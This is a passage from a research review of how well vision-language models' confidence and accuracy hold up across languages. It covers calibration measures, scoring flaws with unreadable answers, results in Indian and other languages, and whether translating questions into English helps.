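| InternVL3 (38 billion) | 55% | 77% | 22 points |

Larger models were no better calibrated, and asking the models to reason or rephrasing the request for confidence didn't reliably help either. Agreement among a model's repeated answers is also a limited guide to whether they are right. A model can give the same wrong answer 19 times out of 20, and on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no, agreement separated Qwen3-VL-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of only 55%.

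A simple correction after the fact did. Platt scaling fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$, on questions with known answers and converts each confidence $c$ into a new one:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ac + b)}}$$

For the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it lowered the ECE of stated confidence from 41.9% to 4.2% on open questions and from 24.3% to 3.8% on questions with fixed answers. But like temperature scaling, it kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so AUROC didn't change, and a confident misreading of a scan still ranked above a correct reading given with less confidence.

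Changing how confidence ranks the answers takes new information. Byun and colleagues added a signal of whether the answer depends on the image, based on how the model's output changes when the image is altered. This raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average and by 7.3 points on open questions. On questions with fixed answers, adding the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" helped more. None of this involves retraining the model, but fitting the correction requires labelled answers. Testing on the other half of the bilingual dataset could show whether a correction fitted in English works in a second language.

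*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion about size. It applied conformal prediction to VLMs on six multiple-choice tests, producing sets of answer options meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. Larger models mostly needed smaller sets. InternVL3's sets shrank from an average of 4.6 options with 1 billion parameters to 3.7 with 8 billion, as accuracy rose from 40% to 57%. One exception was on MMMU, an easier relative of MMMU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters needed slightly larger sets than the version with 3 billion, despite being 12 percentage points more accurate.

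Set size isn't enough to support Azad and colleagues' conclusion that "models that know more also know better what they don't know". A model that is right 95% of the time and gives its chosen option a probability of 0.95 on every question would have sets of one option, the smallest useful size, even though its confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Conformal prediction also sets a new threshold for each model, which compensates for overconfidence. The two studies are therefore compatible, because larger VLMs tend to know more but can still be just as overconfident as smaller ones. One of the six tests, WorldMedQA-V, contains medical exam questions in several languages, but Azad and colleagues don't report results by language.

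### Where accuracy is lowest

Averages over many kinds of image can hide the cases where a warning matters most. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight ways of measuring uncertainty on 12 VLMs, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions, 210 for each of eight kinds of medical image. The questions were all in English, and the paper lists other languages as future work.

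The probability of the chosen option's letter was among the best measures for ranking answers in 11 of the 12 models, though it was badly calibrated in several. But the kind of image mattered more than the method. The most accurate model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, got 69% of the MRI questions right, and its confidence was most reliable on those questions. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, accuracy was only 32% to 34%, ECE was around 40%, and AUROC was at most about 60% with every method. For Molmo-7B, though, one of the measures ranked answers better on the kinds of image where accuracy was lower.

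If a VLM's confidence follows the same pattern across languages as it does across kinds of image, it will be least useful in the languages the model handles worst. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in text models, whose confidence generally ranked answers less well in other languages than in English.

Fazla and colleagues also replaced the right answer to each question with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell by 12 to 33 points, depending on the model, and uncertainty rarely rose to match. GPT-4.1 mini lost 12 points of accuracy and its ECE rose by 11 to 13 points with every method, so its confidence hardly changed.

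Answers that changed from right to wrong after the edit had usually been less certain on the original question. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the best uncertainty measure had an AUROC of 65% for predicting which answers would change. The AUROC was 80% when the researchers added the "none" option but left the right answer in place.

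## Vision-language models questioned in languages other than English

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared how well a VLM's confidence matches its accuracy in different languages. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) comes close. It applied a method for estimating uncertainty to models that match pictures with captions, using labels in English, Swahili, French and Chinese. But those models don't write answers, and the paper reports their accuracy in each language, not how well their confidence matches it.

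An answer therefore has to be inferred from how much accuracy VLMs lose when only the language of the question changes, and from how confident they are when they are wrong.

### The same pictures in six Indian languages

*Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (Swastik R, 2026) tested eight VLMs on 980 maths and science questions with images, taken from three English benchmarks (MathVista, ScienceQA and MMMU). Each model answered every question in English, Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu and Kannada. Machine translation produced the non-English text, and the images stayed the same.

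| VLM | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Indian languages | Drop in points | Drop on ScienceQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 43.2% | 11.3 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 51.8% | 42.0% | 9.8 | −2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 55.4% | 40.5% | 14.9 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 64.9% | 40.0% | 24.9 | 21.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | 50.3% | 34.8% | 15.5 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 51.3% | 30.5% | 20.8 | 24.8 |
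| InternVL2.5 (8 billion) | 45.6% | 25.2% | 20.4 | 36.8 |
| Aya Vision (8 billion) | 42.0% | 20.2% | 21.9 | 38.4 |

All eight models were less accurate in each of the six Indian languages than in English. Qwen3-VL had the highest accuracy in English but also the largest overall drop. Every model lost more accuracy in the Dravidian languages (Tamil, Telugu and Kannada) than in the other three, though for Gemma 3 the difference was only 0.1 points.

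The overall drops are probably overestimated, for two reasons. One is bad translation, which can lead a model to answer wrongly even if it understands the language. A language model checked 300 of the translated questions and found a major error or omission in 19%, although no native speaker has confirmed its judgments. In one Hindi question, "What is the mean of the numbers?" had become "What is the meaning of the numbers?"

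The other reason is a flaw in the scoring. For 114 MathVista questions, an answer had to match the English text of the right option, and translation often changed that text, sometimes only by adding a space ("6cm" became "6 cm"). For the five models that Swastik R reached through an online service, the scoring program could mark answers correct on all 114 questions in English but on only 24 or 25 in each Indian language. This could increase a model's drop by as much as 9.2 points, which is nearly all of Gemma 3's drop. The three smallest models ran locally with a different scoring program, which marked no answers to the 114 questions correct in any language.

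The ScienceQA results avoid this flaw, and only 5% of the sampled ScienceQA translations had major errors. On those 400 questions, Gemma 3 scored slightly higher in the Indian languages than in English, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower, and the other six models scored 16 to 38 points lower. So the language gap is real for most of these models, though its size varies widely.

English text, such as axis titles and labels, also appears in 43% of the images, so a question in Tamil may come with a chart in English. That could help a model that performs better in English than in Tamil, or it could hurt because the model has to match a Tamil term to an English label.

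### Answers that the scoring program couldn't read

The scoring program gave zero both to wrong answers and to answers it couldn't read. For multiple-choice questions, it looked for a Latin letter from A to D. It didn't recognize option letters in Indian scripts, the words for yes and no, or the text of an option, so a model that answered in Hindi with the full text of the right option but no letter got no credit.

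Such failures were much more common in some languages than in others. The program couldn't read 9% of Aya Vision's answers in English, but it couldn't read 59% of them in Telugu. Dividing each accuracy by the share of readable answers gives a rough idea of how much this matters:

| VLM | Unreadable, English | Unreadable, Indian languages | Drop, all answers | Drop, readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
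| GPT-4o | 6% | 7% | 11 points | 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 7% | 20% | 21 points | 17 points |
| Aya Vision (8 billion) | 9% | 38% | 22 points | 14 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL (32 billion) | 21% | 18% | 16 points | 21 points |

About a third of Aya Vision's drop disappears. The larger Qwen2.5-VL's drop grows instead, because the model often wrote long English solutions to numerical problems without a clean final number. This made its measured English accuracy too low, so the language gap looked smaller than it was.

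The same failures would distort a measurement of calibration. Suppose a model gives every answer the same confidence $a$, and exactly that share of its readable answers is right, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. If a share $f$ of all its answers is unreadable and counts as wrong, the measured accuracy falls to $(1-f)a$ while mean confidence stays at $a$. The ECE is then

$$\text{ECE} = a - (1-f)\,a = f a$$

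About 28% of Aya Vision's readable answers were right in Telugu, and about 46% in English. With its failure rates, the formula gives an ECE of 17% in Telugu and 4% in English. The whole difference came from the program that reads the answers, but a researcher would report that the model is much worse calibrated in Telugu.

With other failure rates, the bias can favour the other language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of text models in 16 African languages, tried counting unreadable responses as wrong. This raised average ECE by 3 to 4 points in the African languages and by 5 to 6 points in English, so it would have hidden part of any gap between them.

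Excluding unreadable answers can also skew the comparison, because the remaining questions differ between languages and may be easier than those left out. It is safer to report calibration with and without the unreadable answers, along with the rate of such answers in each language.

Asking for longer answers can make more of them unreadable. When Swastik R told the smaller Qwen2.5-VL to think step by step in the language of the question, unreadable answers rose by 13 points in Bengali and 17 in Kannada. Accuracy fell by 14 points in Bengali and 11 in Kannada, but by only 2 in English. Unreadable answers don't explain the whole drop, since accuracy among readable answers also fell in five of the six languages. A VLM asked to reason and then state its confidence in Kannada will probably give some answers that can't be read.

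### Exams, photographs and newer models

Tests translated from English don't reflect the exams that people take in their own languages. *Kaleidoscope* (Salazar, Fernández Burda et al., 2025) contains 20,911 multiple-choice questions from real exams in 18 languages, all in their original wording. About 55% of them need an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the 11 models tested, got 56% of the image questions and 74% of the text-only questions right.

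Because the questions come from real exams, they differ from language to language. All the models did better on average in languages with Latin scripts than in the others. Accuracy was highest in Lithuanian, even though it has far less training text than English or Spanish, perhaps because the Lithuanian exams lean towards social sciences and humanities. The Telugu exams cover a single subject, and every question has an image. A low score in Telugu could come from the language, the subject or the images, so we can't tell from these results how much accuracy a model loses by switching language.

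*Kaleidoscope* confirms that unreadable answers occur with more than one scoring program. GPT-4o gave no valid answer to 10.5% of the image questions. Pangea, a model trained on 39 languages, gave no valid answer to 452 of the 1,000 Telugu questions. Invalid answers were concentrated in languages with less training data and non-Latin scripts, though GPT-4o and Claude also declined many English questions about health.

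Salazar and colleagues also retested the smaller Qwen2.5-VL on the questions without their images. Its accuracy fell only from 36.9% to 33.4%, still above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. Much of what it got right on these visual exams evidently came from the text.

In *IndicVisionBench*, Faraz, Akash and colleagues (2025) provide a better, though small, comparison between languages. They translated questions about 106 images of Indian culture from English into ten Indian languages and had GPT-4o grade the models' short answers from 0 to 10. They also tested three of the models without the images.

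| VLM | English | Indian languages, average | Lowest language | Gain from image, English | Gain from image, Indian languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.22 | 7.94 | 7.57 (Kannada) | 4.08 | 3.34 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion) | 6.98 | 6.65 | 5.94 (Odia) | 3.73 | 2.47 |
| Chitrarth-1 (7 billion) | 5.95 | 5.45 | 4.68 (Malayalam) | 1.77 | 1.35 |

The differences between languages are much smaller here than in the audit by Swastik R. Gemini scored slightly higher in Hindi than in English. Short factual questions about a picture may depend less on language than physics problems do.

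The models may not use images less in Indian languages, even though the last two columns seem to suggest it. In Swastik R's results, removing the images lowered the smaller Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy by 15.5 points in English and by 5 to 10 in the Indian languages. However, 26% of its English responses without an image contained a phrase such as "I don't" or "cannot". Among readable answers, the loss in English was 7.3 points, which is within the range for the Indian languages.

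A different explanation is that the models responded more often in English that they couldn't see anything. When the image was missing, the share of Qwen's answers that were unreadable rose by 18 points in English but by only about 5 in the Indian languages. In *IndicVisionBench*, Gemini and Gemma both scored lower without images in English than in any Indian language, as would happen if they declined to answer more often in English and guessed more often in the other languages. Neither study tested this explanation directly. If it is right, the models' answers show less doubt about a missing picture in Telugu than in English.

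Faraz and colleagues asked questions with false premises, and a model scored well only if it objected to the premise. Gemini averaged 5.8 out of 10 in English and 5.7 in Punjabi, but 3.2 in Kannada and 2.7 in Telugu. These questions were about different images in each language, which may explain part of the difference.

Some models current in 2026 are still less accurate in some languages than in English. *ORBIT* (2026) tested Gemma 4 on checking claims against text and image evidence. For English claims, accuracy was 48% with English evidence, 47% with Spanish evidence and 35% with Tigrinya evidence. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2 answered 90% of the English radiology questions correctly and 68% of the Chinese ones, while Gemini 3 Pro answered 93% and 87% correctly. The English and Chinese questions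 were different, so harder Chinese questions may explain part of GPT-5.2's 22-point gap, but Gemini's much smaller gap on the same questions suggests that they don't explain all of it.

It is also hard to predict which languages will be affected. *MultiInpaintCOCO* (2026) tested fine-grained recognition of the same images in several languages. The weakest explanation it considered was a language's position in a widely used ranking of language resources, with an average correlation of 0.34. The ranking is six years old and partly reflects resources, such as dictionaries, that play little role in training a VLM.

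### Different mistakes about the same picture

An average accuracy can stay the same in two languages while the individual answers change. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Traveling Across Languages*, measured this with a test called KnowRecall, which has 3,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs of 1,500 landmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the questions in English and translated them into 14 other languages. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the numbers of right answers in two languages and $B$ is the number of questions answered correctly in both, then

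$$\text{consistency} = \frac{B}{2R_1} + \frac{B}{2R_2}$$

This measure is the share of correct answers in one language that are also correct in the other, averaged over both directions. Wang and colleagues compared each landmark's local language with the other 14 languages.

| VLM | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, local language | Accuracy, other languages | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.3% | 69.2% | 64.4% | 85.9% |
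| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 56.6% | 55.2% | 51.0% | 80.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 43.8% | 38.7% | 35.1% | 58.3% |

If correct answers in the two languages were independent, consistency would equal the average of the two accuracies, about 67% for GPT-4o and 37% for LLaVA-1.5. Both models were much more consistent than that. But about one in seven of GPT-4o's correct answers became wrong when the language changed, even though its accuracy was almost identical in English and in the local languages. The same model may answer a question about Tokyo Tower correctly in Japanese and incorrectly in French.

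Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that had the model identify the landmark, translate the question into English and then reason. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64.4% to 69.0% in the other languages and from 68.3% to 73.1% in English. These gains were similar even though English questions need no translation, so they probably came from the reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 6.5 points in the other languages and 3.6 in English, so translation may have helped it a little.

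Their other test, VisRecall, has the model describe a landmark from memory, without an image, in nine languages. A program then scores how well the description fits real photographs. Consistency was between 94% and 98% for all models, but these figures can't be compared with KnowRecall's because VisRecall's formula compares the sizes of scores instead of counting right answers. The results are also weak evidence of how a model handles a user's photo, since the model has no picture to misread.

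When a VLM describes a picture, it may mention objects that aren't there, an error called object hallucination. Earlier studies found that its frequency differs between languages even when the picture and the meaning of the question are the same. In *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in InternVL3.5, a VLM with 14 billion parameters, using 100 images and ten languages, including Japanese, Hindi and Malay.

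Attention is the mechanism by which the model weights different parts of its input. Just before the model started to write, its attention was spread over the image in almost the same way in all ten languages, with an average similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The model therefore seems to draw on much the same parts of the picture at the start, whatever the language.

The differences between languages grew as the model wrote. Zheng and colleagues had the model write descriptions freely, and also fed it the same reference description translated into each language. In all ten languages, the model's internal state moved further from its state for English when it wrote freely. The rate of hallucinated objects rose from 1.4% in the first part of the description to 6.6% in the last. They attribute this to small differences between languages that accumulate because each new word depends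 on the words before it.

The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Hallucinations became more frequent in every language, which would also happen if long descriptions were harder to keep accurate. That wouldn't explain why one language has more of them than another.

Zheng and colleagues' correction weakens the part of the internal state that isn't shared between languages, while protecting the directions that respond to the image. It lowered the share of mentioned objects that weren't in the picture from 4.5% to 3.9%, averaged over the ten languages. They also retested CLAIM, a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues that adjusts the attention components that vary most between languages. CLAIM lowered the share only to 4.3%, a difference that could be chance. That result is less surprising if attention to the image hardly differs between languages.

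The position of these errors matters for confidence because a single score for a whole description can't show that the last sentence is less reliable than the first. Token probabilities may not show it either, because once a model has written that the cassava seller has a basket of sweet potatoes, the next words about sweet potatoes become likely. Similarly, Welch and colleagues found that a model's own reasoning made its wrong final answers look certain.

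### From lost accuracy to overconfidence

What follows is an inference from these results, not a measurement. Suppose a model's mean confidence equals its accuracy in English, and its accuracy is $d$ points lower in another language. It can stay calibrated only if its mean confidence also falls by $d$ points. If confidence falls by only a fraction $k$ of the drop, overconfidence grows by

$$\text{Gap} = -kd - (-d) = (1-k)\,d$$

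The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL is the best model to try this on. It was one of the three that Swastik R ran locally, so the scoring flaw in MathVista didn't inflate its 20.8-point drop in accuracy. The table shows its average overconfidence in the six Indian languages if its confidence falls as much as its accuracy, half as much or not at all. The last column assumes it was already overconfident by 30 points in English.

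| Fall in mean confidence | Overconfidence, if calibrated in English | Same, readable answers only | Overconfidence, if 30 points too confident in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| as much as accuracy | 0 points | 0 points | 30 points |
| half as much | 10 points | 8 points | 40 points |
| not at all | 21 points | 17 points | 51 points |

Even a model that was perfectly calibrated in English would have an ECE of at least 21% in the bottom row. A low ECE isn't guaranteed in the top row, because confidence could fall by the right amount on average but on the wrong questions.

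For this model, 30 points is closer to the true value than zero. Xuan and colleagues tested it on university-level questions in English, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 50%. On everyday photographs, its token probabilities were close to 1 for right and wrong answers alike, so there is little reason to expect Tamil to lower them. However, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, these extreme values may come partly from the very short answers, where one token can take almost all the probability.

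Other VLM results also suggest that confidence would fall too little. When the evidence needed for an answer is blurred or missing, accuracy falls but confidence often stays high. In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Qwen3-VL's mean confidence was 91% to 93% with one or both of the maps discussed in a dialogue, and 86% with neither. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), many of the answers that depended least on the image were both wrong and among the model's more confident ones. These results may not carry over to a change of language, because a model might detect unfamiliar words more readily than a picture it can't make out.

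The closest evidence on the effect of language itself comes from text models that return a probability for each option. Du and colleagues found that these models' confidence fell about half as much as their accuracy, which dropped by only 3.5 points. Nobody knows whether confidence would still fall half as much if accuracy dropped by 20 points.

However, LLaMA3, a text model, was underconfident in most languages other than English, so confidence can fall by more than accuracy does. Newer VLMs are also better calibrated in English. On ultrasound cases, *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* measured an ECE of about 10% for GPT-5 with the best of several methods. For Gemini 3 Pro, ECE was 12% when confidence was estimated from repeated answers and 22% when the model stated it. If a model's confidence tracks its accuracy across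 English questions, it might also do so when the questions are in Chinese, but these results don't test that.

Only one experiment shows how a VLM's certainty changes with the language when the image stays the same, and its questions have no right answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to pick an item they preferred from a picture, 50 times in each language. Kimi K2.5 chose a green star all 50 times when the instructions were in Chinese, and 38 times when they were in English. If agreement among samples were used as confidence, it would be 100% in Chinese and 76% in English. Qwen 3.6 Plus chose the star about 40 times in both languages. Switching from English to another language can therefore raise this kind of confidence substantially, but it doesn't in every model.

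For small open VLMs on hard visual questions, overconfidence therefore most likely grows by at least half of the accuracy drop, or roughly 10 to 20 points for Qwen2.5-VL in the Indian languages. The estimate is much lower for models that lose little accuracy, because overconfidence can't grow by more than accuracy falls unless confidence rises. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scores almost the same across languages on simple questions about photographs, so it has little room to become more overconfident on them. This doesn't show that it is well calibrated in English.

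A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Swastik R has released the translated questions, images and code, along with a list of 693 questions in which automatic checks found no translation problem in any language. The test would involve asking an open VLM these questions again and recording the probability of each option, which would also avoid most of the unreadable answers.

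## What translating the question into English does to accuracy

A VLM that answers less accurately in Tamil or Swahili than in English might do better if the question is first translated into English. This method, called translate-test, is easy to try because it needs no retraining and works on closed models. But a question about an image can lose more in translation than a text-only question.

### From a Swahili question to a Swahili answer

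Suppose the cassava seller has a handwritten sign, "Muhogo 2,500", and a user uploads a photo of it and asks, "Muhogo ni shilingi ngapi?" (How many shillings is the cassava?).

The application first translates the question and any answer options. The translator has to handle ambiguities such as the missing "he" or "she", as well as distinctions that English doesn't make. Swahili has separate words for a mother's brother ("mjomba") and a father's brother ("amu"). If a question about a family photo offers both as options, both may be translated as "uncle", leaving no single right answer. Local terms can also lose detail, as when "daladala", the shared minibuses of Tanzanian cities, becomes "bus".

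A language model used as a translator can try to answer a question instead of translating it. In *Multilingual VLM Training* (2025), researchers graded 200 questions and their answers from a VLM's training data after translating them from English into another language and back. The lowest grade included cases of this failure. The middle grade was for translations that kept the core meaning but lost details or no longer asked a question.

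Developers also have to decide how the application handles text in the picture. If the sign is left untranslated, the VLM has to connect "cassava" in the question with "muhogo" in the photo. The original question also used "muhogo", so a model could have found the price just by matching the words. But when the picture contains English text, as many did in Swastik R's test, an English question can restore a match that was lost in the Tamil version.

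Translating a sign in a picture means finding the text, translating it and drawing the English in its place without damaging the rest of the picture. Finding and translating the text is hard enough that *VISTA-Bench* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this as a separate ability. The benchmark covers 22 languages and scores the quality of the translation separately from whether it keeps information that depends on the picture.

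The VLM then answers in English, but translated English differs slightly from the English it was trained on. *Translation Deserves Better* (2024) found that machine-translated questions about images have characteristics that human-written ones lack, which can significantly affect the models that answer them.

If the user needs the answer in Swahili, the English answer must be translated back. This doesn't affect a number or an option letter, but it can change the meaning of a phrase. For example, if the question is how a child in a photo should greet an old woman, the right answer is "shikamoo", a greeting that shows respect for elders. A model working in English might answer "hello", which could be translated as "habari", an ordinary greeting that doesn't show that respect.

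### Why translation won easily in 2022

Early results on images strongly favoured translation. In *IGLUE*, Bugliarello, Liu and colleagues (2022) tested multilingual encoders that take images and text. They trained each encoder on English examples of a task, then tested it in other languages, both on the original text and on an English version from Google Translate. The table gives accuracy in seven languages for answering questions about photographs, and in four languages for judging whether a sentence fits an image.

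| Encoder | Questions, English | Questions, direct | Questions, translated | Sentences, English | Sentences, direct | Sentences, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mUNITER | 54.7% | 10.0% | 49.1% | 76.4% | 53.7% | 73.1% |
| xUNITER | 54.8% | 21.7% | 49.2% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 72.8% |
| M³P | 53.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% | 76.9% | 58.3% | 73.4% |
| UC² | 55.2% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 76.4% | 62.1% | 73.7% |

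In every case, translation recovered at least four fifths of the accuracy that the encoder had lost by leaving English.

How these encoders were trained explains much of this. mUNITER and xUNITER trained alternately on images with English captions and on Wikipedia text in about 100 languages, so they had no images with captions in other languages, such as German or Bengali. M³P trained on English captions with some words replaced by dictionary translations. UC² trained on whole captions translated into five languages, and it did best on direct questions, especially in four of those five. Once the question was in English, the multilingual training hardly mattered. UNITER, which was trained only on English, scored 50.6% on the translated questions, about the same as UC².

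Part of the models' failure on untranslated questions also came from trouble answering the questions rather than understanding them. The encoders had to choose from 1,842 possible answers and had learned to do so only from English questions. When Bugliarello and colleagues trained mUNITER further on target-language questions about at most 48 images, its accuracy rose from 10% to 37%, still well short of the 49% it reached with translation.

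Translation helped less when the pictures were unfamiliar, because the unfamiliar objects remained after the text was put into English. In one task, native speakers chose images from their own culture and wrote descriptions of them, and the encoders judged whether each description was true. The best score was 57.3% with the original descriptions and 64.2% with English translations, while guessing would score 50%. The best encoder reached 71.9% on a similar English test with different images, so translation closed only about half of the gap between the original-language and English scores. It closed about nine tenths of the gap on captions that people had written from scratch for ordinary photographs.

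### Small models that translate for themselves

Today's VLMs contain a language model that has read large amounts of text in many languages, so they start from a much better position than those encoders. They can also translate the question themselves. *Language-Specific Layer Matters* (2025) tried this with small open VLMs, and the results went both ways. These are the scores of LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters on two tests:

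| Test and language | Direct | Model translates first |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about images, Hindi | 38.1% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning about images, Thai | 38.8% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning about images, Russian | 41.3% | 59.2% |
| Visual question answering, Hindi | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| Visual question answering, Thai | 14.6% | 8.6% |
| Visual question answering, Romanian | 21.9% | 4.8% |

The paper attributes losses from prompts of this kind mainly to the models' poor translations from languages they know less well. But with the same model translating, accuracy in Thai rose 16 points on one test and fell 6 on the other. The last step of the pipeline may be responsible. A model that solves the task in English may also answer in English, and a scoring program that expects a Romanian word would mark that answer wrong. The gains in the upper half of the table also look too large, since the model scored only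 47.8% on that test's English questions. The questions may not be equally hard in each language.

Telling Qwen-VL-Chat to translate the question and think in English, without writing the translation down, cut its average accuracy from 47.9% to 42.5% on one multiple-choice test and from 49.8% to 40.6% on another. A written translation left both averages almost unchanged.

### Vietnamese exams and the reversal

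Translation can lower accuracy for stronger models. For *VMMU*, Dang, Vo and colleagues (2025) collected 2,548 Vietnamese multiple-choice questions that need a picture, from school-leaving exams, driving tests and IQ tests. To test translation, they gave five closed VLMs 210 of these questions, with the question and options as text and the diagram, map or traffic scene as a separate image.

OpenAI's o3 translated the questions and answer options into English, and Google Translate replaced the text inside the images with English. Native speakers checked both and found 6% of the translated images faulty. Nano Banana 2, an image-generating model, made new versions of those images.

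| VLM | Accuracy, Vietnamese | Accuracy, English | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.4% | 88.6% | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.4% | 76.2% | −13 |
| o3 | 81.4% | 78.1% | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.1% | 66.2% | −2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.1% | 69.1% | +4 |

Translating the questions into English lowered accuracy by 2.47 points on average. Dang and colleagues give two reasons. First, Vietnamese terms for traffic rules, geography and chemical names don't always have an exact English equivalent, so translation can change their meaning. Second, strong models already handle Vietnamese well, so translation adds errors without any benefit.

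Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment is small. The five models together lost a net 26 right answers out of 1,050, and for most of the models the change could be chance. All five answered the same translations, so one bad translation could count against every model. If drifting terms caused the losses, most of them should be in subjects like driving and geography, with almost none in the IQ puzzles, but the overall scores aren't enough to check this. The researchers translated the text and the images together, so the redrawn images could also have caused the losses. Still, the results are good evidence that translating Vietnamese questions into English doesn't make these models much more accurate, even when native speakers check the translations.

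A second experiment in the same study shows how developers could wrongly credit English for a gain that comes from converting images to text. In the main test, the models received each exam page as a single image containing the question, options and picture. Supplying the same Vietnamese words as text, with the picture cropped out, raised accuracy for all 11 models that Dang and colleagues tried, by 8 points on average. Claude Sonnet 4 rose from 50.6% to 64.4%. Anyone who photographs a page and sends it through translate-test gets this benefit too, because the translator has to turn the page into text first. A fair comparison would test the English translation against the typed-out question in the original language.

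Dang and colleagues also found that the VLMs that don't reason before answering were substantially more overconfident on the Vietnamese questions than those that do.

Results in Polish suggest that the reversal depends on how well the model knows the language. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tested VLMs on Polish questions about images, both in the original and in English translation. Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, the strongest model in Polish, lost about 7 points in English. Claude Sonnet 5 and the larger Gemma 4 also did worse, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B gained 8.3 points. GPT-5.4 was an exception, improving in English despite a high score in Polish.

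The researchers also translated the questions into German, with similar results. The strongest model lost about as much accuracy as it did in English, and Qwen3.5-9B gained 6.1 points. So the strongest model's loss probably comes from translating the question out of Polish at all, rather than from a weakness in English.

### Which questions survive translation

Two studies of text models show how much accuracy depends on what a question is about. Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Model with Knowledge Oriented Language Specific Simple Question Answering*, wrote 2,147 short factual questions in nine languages, including Thai, Arabic and Hungarian. They took the facts from Wikipedia. They classed a fact as general if its article exists in many languages, such as the capital of Lombardy, and as language-specific if its article exists in only one, such as the ancestral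 home of a Korean clan. GPT-4o answered 90% of the general questions correctly and 34% of the language-specific ones.

Translating the questions into English improved accuracy on the general questions for most of the 12 models and most languages. On the language-specific questions, the models generally did better with the original. This may be because English Wikipedia has no article on the subjects of these questions, so the models probably learned what they know about them in the original language. Translation made the models' stated confidence slightly better calibrated on both kinds of question.

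Names make this worse. One Chinese question is translated as "Which Cantonese opera singer did Wu Qianfeng apprentice under?", and the expected answer is "Chan Fei Nong". The spelling "Wu Qianfeng" follows Mandarin pronunciation, while "Chan Fei Nong" follows Cantonese. A model that learned about both people under their Chinese names, or under other English spellings, may not recognize them.

*MultiNRC* (Fabbri, Mares and colleagues, 2025) tests reasoning instead of recall. Native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese wrote 1,055 questions, 45% of which could not be translated because they rely on grammar or wordplay. One French riddle works only because "mon chien Michel" (my dog Michel) sounds like Mont Saint-Michel. People wrote English versions of the remaining questions that kept the original logic. The table shows the average change in accuracy for 14 text models when given the English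 versions.

| Type of question | French | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths that needs local knowledge | +1.0 points | +19.1 points | +12.5 points |
| Culture and traditions | −5.0 points | +3.5 points | +1.4 points |

The maths problems are also local, since they involve old units, holidays, taxes and the like. Fabbri and colleagues think models recall such background facts more reliably in English, while the culture questions need knowledge so specific that models often lack it in any language. In one French problem, o3 had to identify the value of a silver coin with a golden edge. It answered two euros in French and one euro, which is correct, in English. Whether a question is about local matters may therefore be less important than whether people have written about those matters in English.

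Two features of the design could exaggerate the gain. Fabbri and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five models had failed in the original language, so some of those failures were chance errors that a second attempt in English would correct. But models outside that group of five gained about as much. GPT-4.1, for example, gained 18 points on the Spanish maths problems. The human translators may also have made some questions easier. One Spanish problem gives the price of a fridge as "20 milagritos", slang for 20,000 pesos, and a translator who writes out the number removes the need to interpret the slang.

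The benefit seems to come from the question's English wording, not from reasoning in English. When Fabbri and colleagues left the maths problems in the original language and told the models to reason in English, average accuracy changed by less than two points in each language. When the models translated all 1,055 questions themselves, average accuracy fell from 31.5% to 30.4%. Those questions include the puns, so the drop doesn't show how well the models would have translated the maths problems.

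### Letting the model decide

If translation helps with some questions and not others, an application could translate only when it's likely to help. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, trained text models to decide when to translate. They had noticed that when a model misunderstands a question, its written reasoning often contains doubts about the question's meaning, but its final answer still sounds confident. Their method lets the model respond to those doubts by calling an outside translator in the middle of its reasoning.

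The training signal comes from trying both routes. For each training question $q$, the model answers four times from the original and four times with an English translation. If $d(q)$ and $t(q)$ are the shares of right answers, translation counts as useful when

$$t(q) \ge d(q) + 0.5$$

A question that the model gets right once out of four directly and three times out of four with the translation just qualifies.

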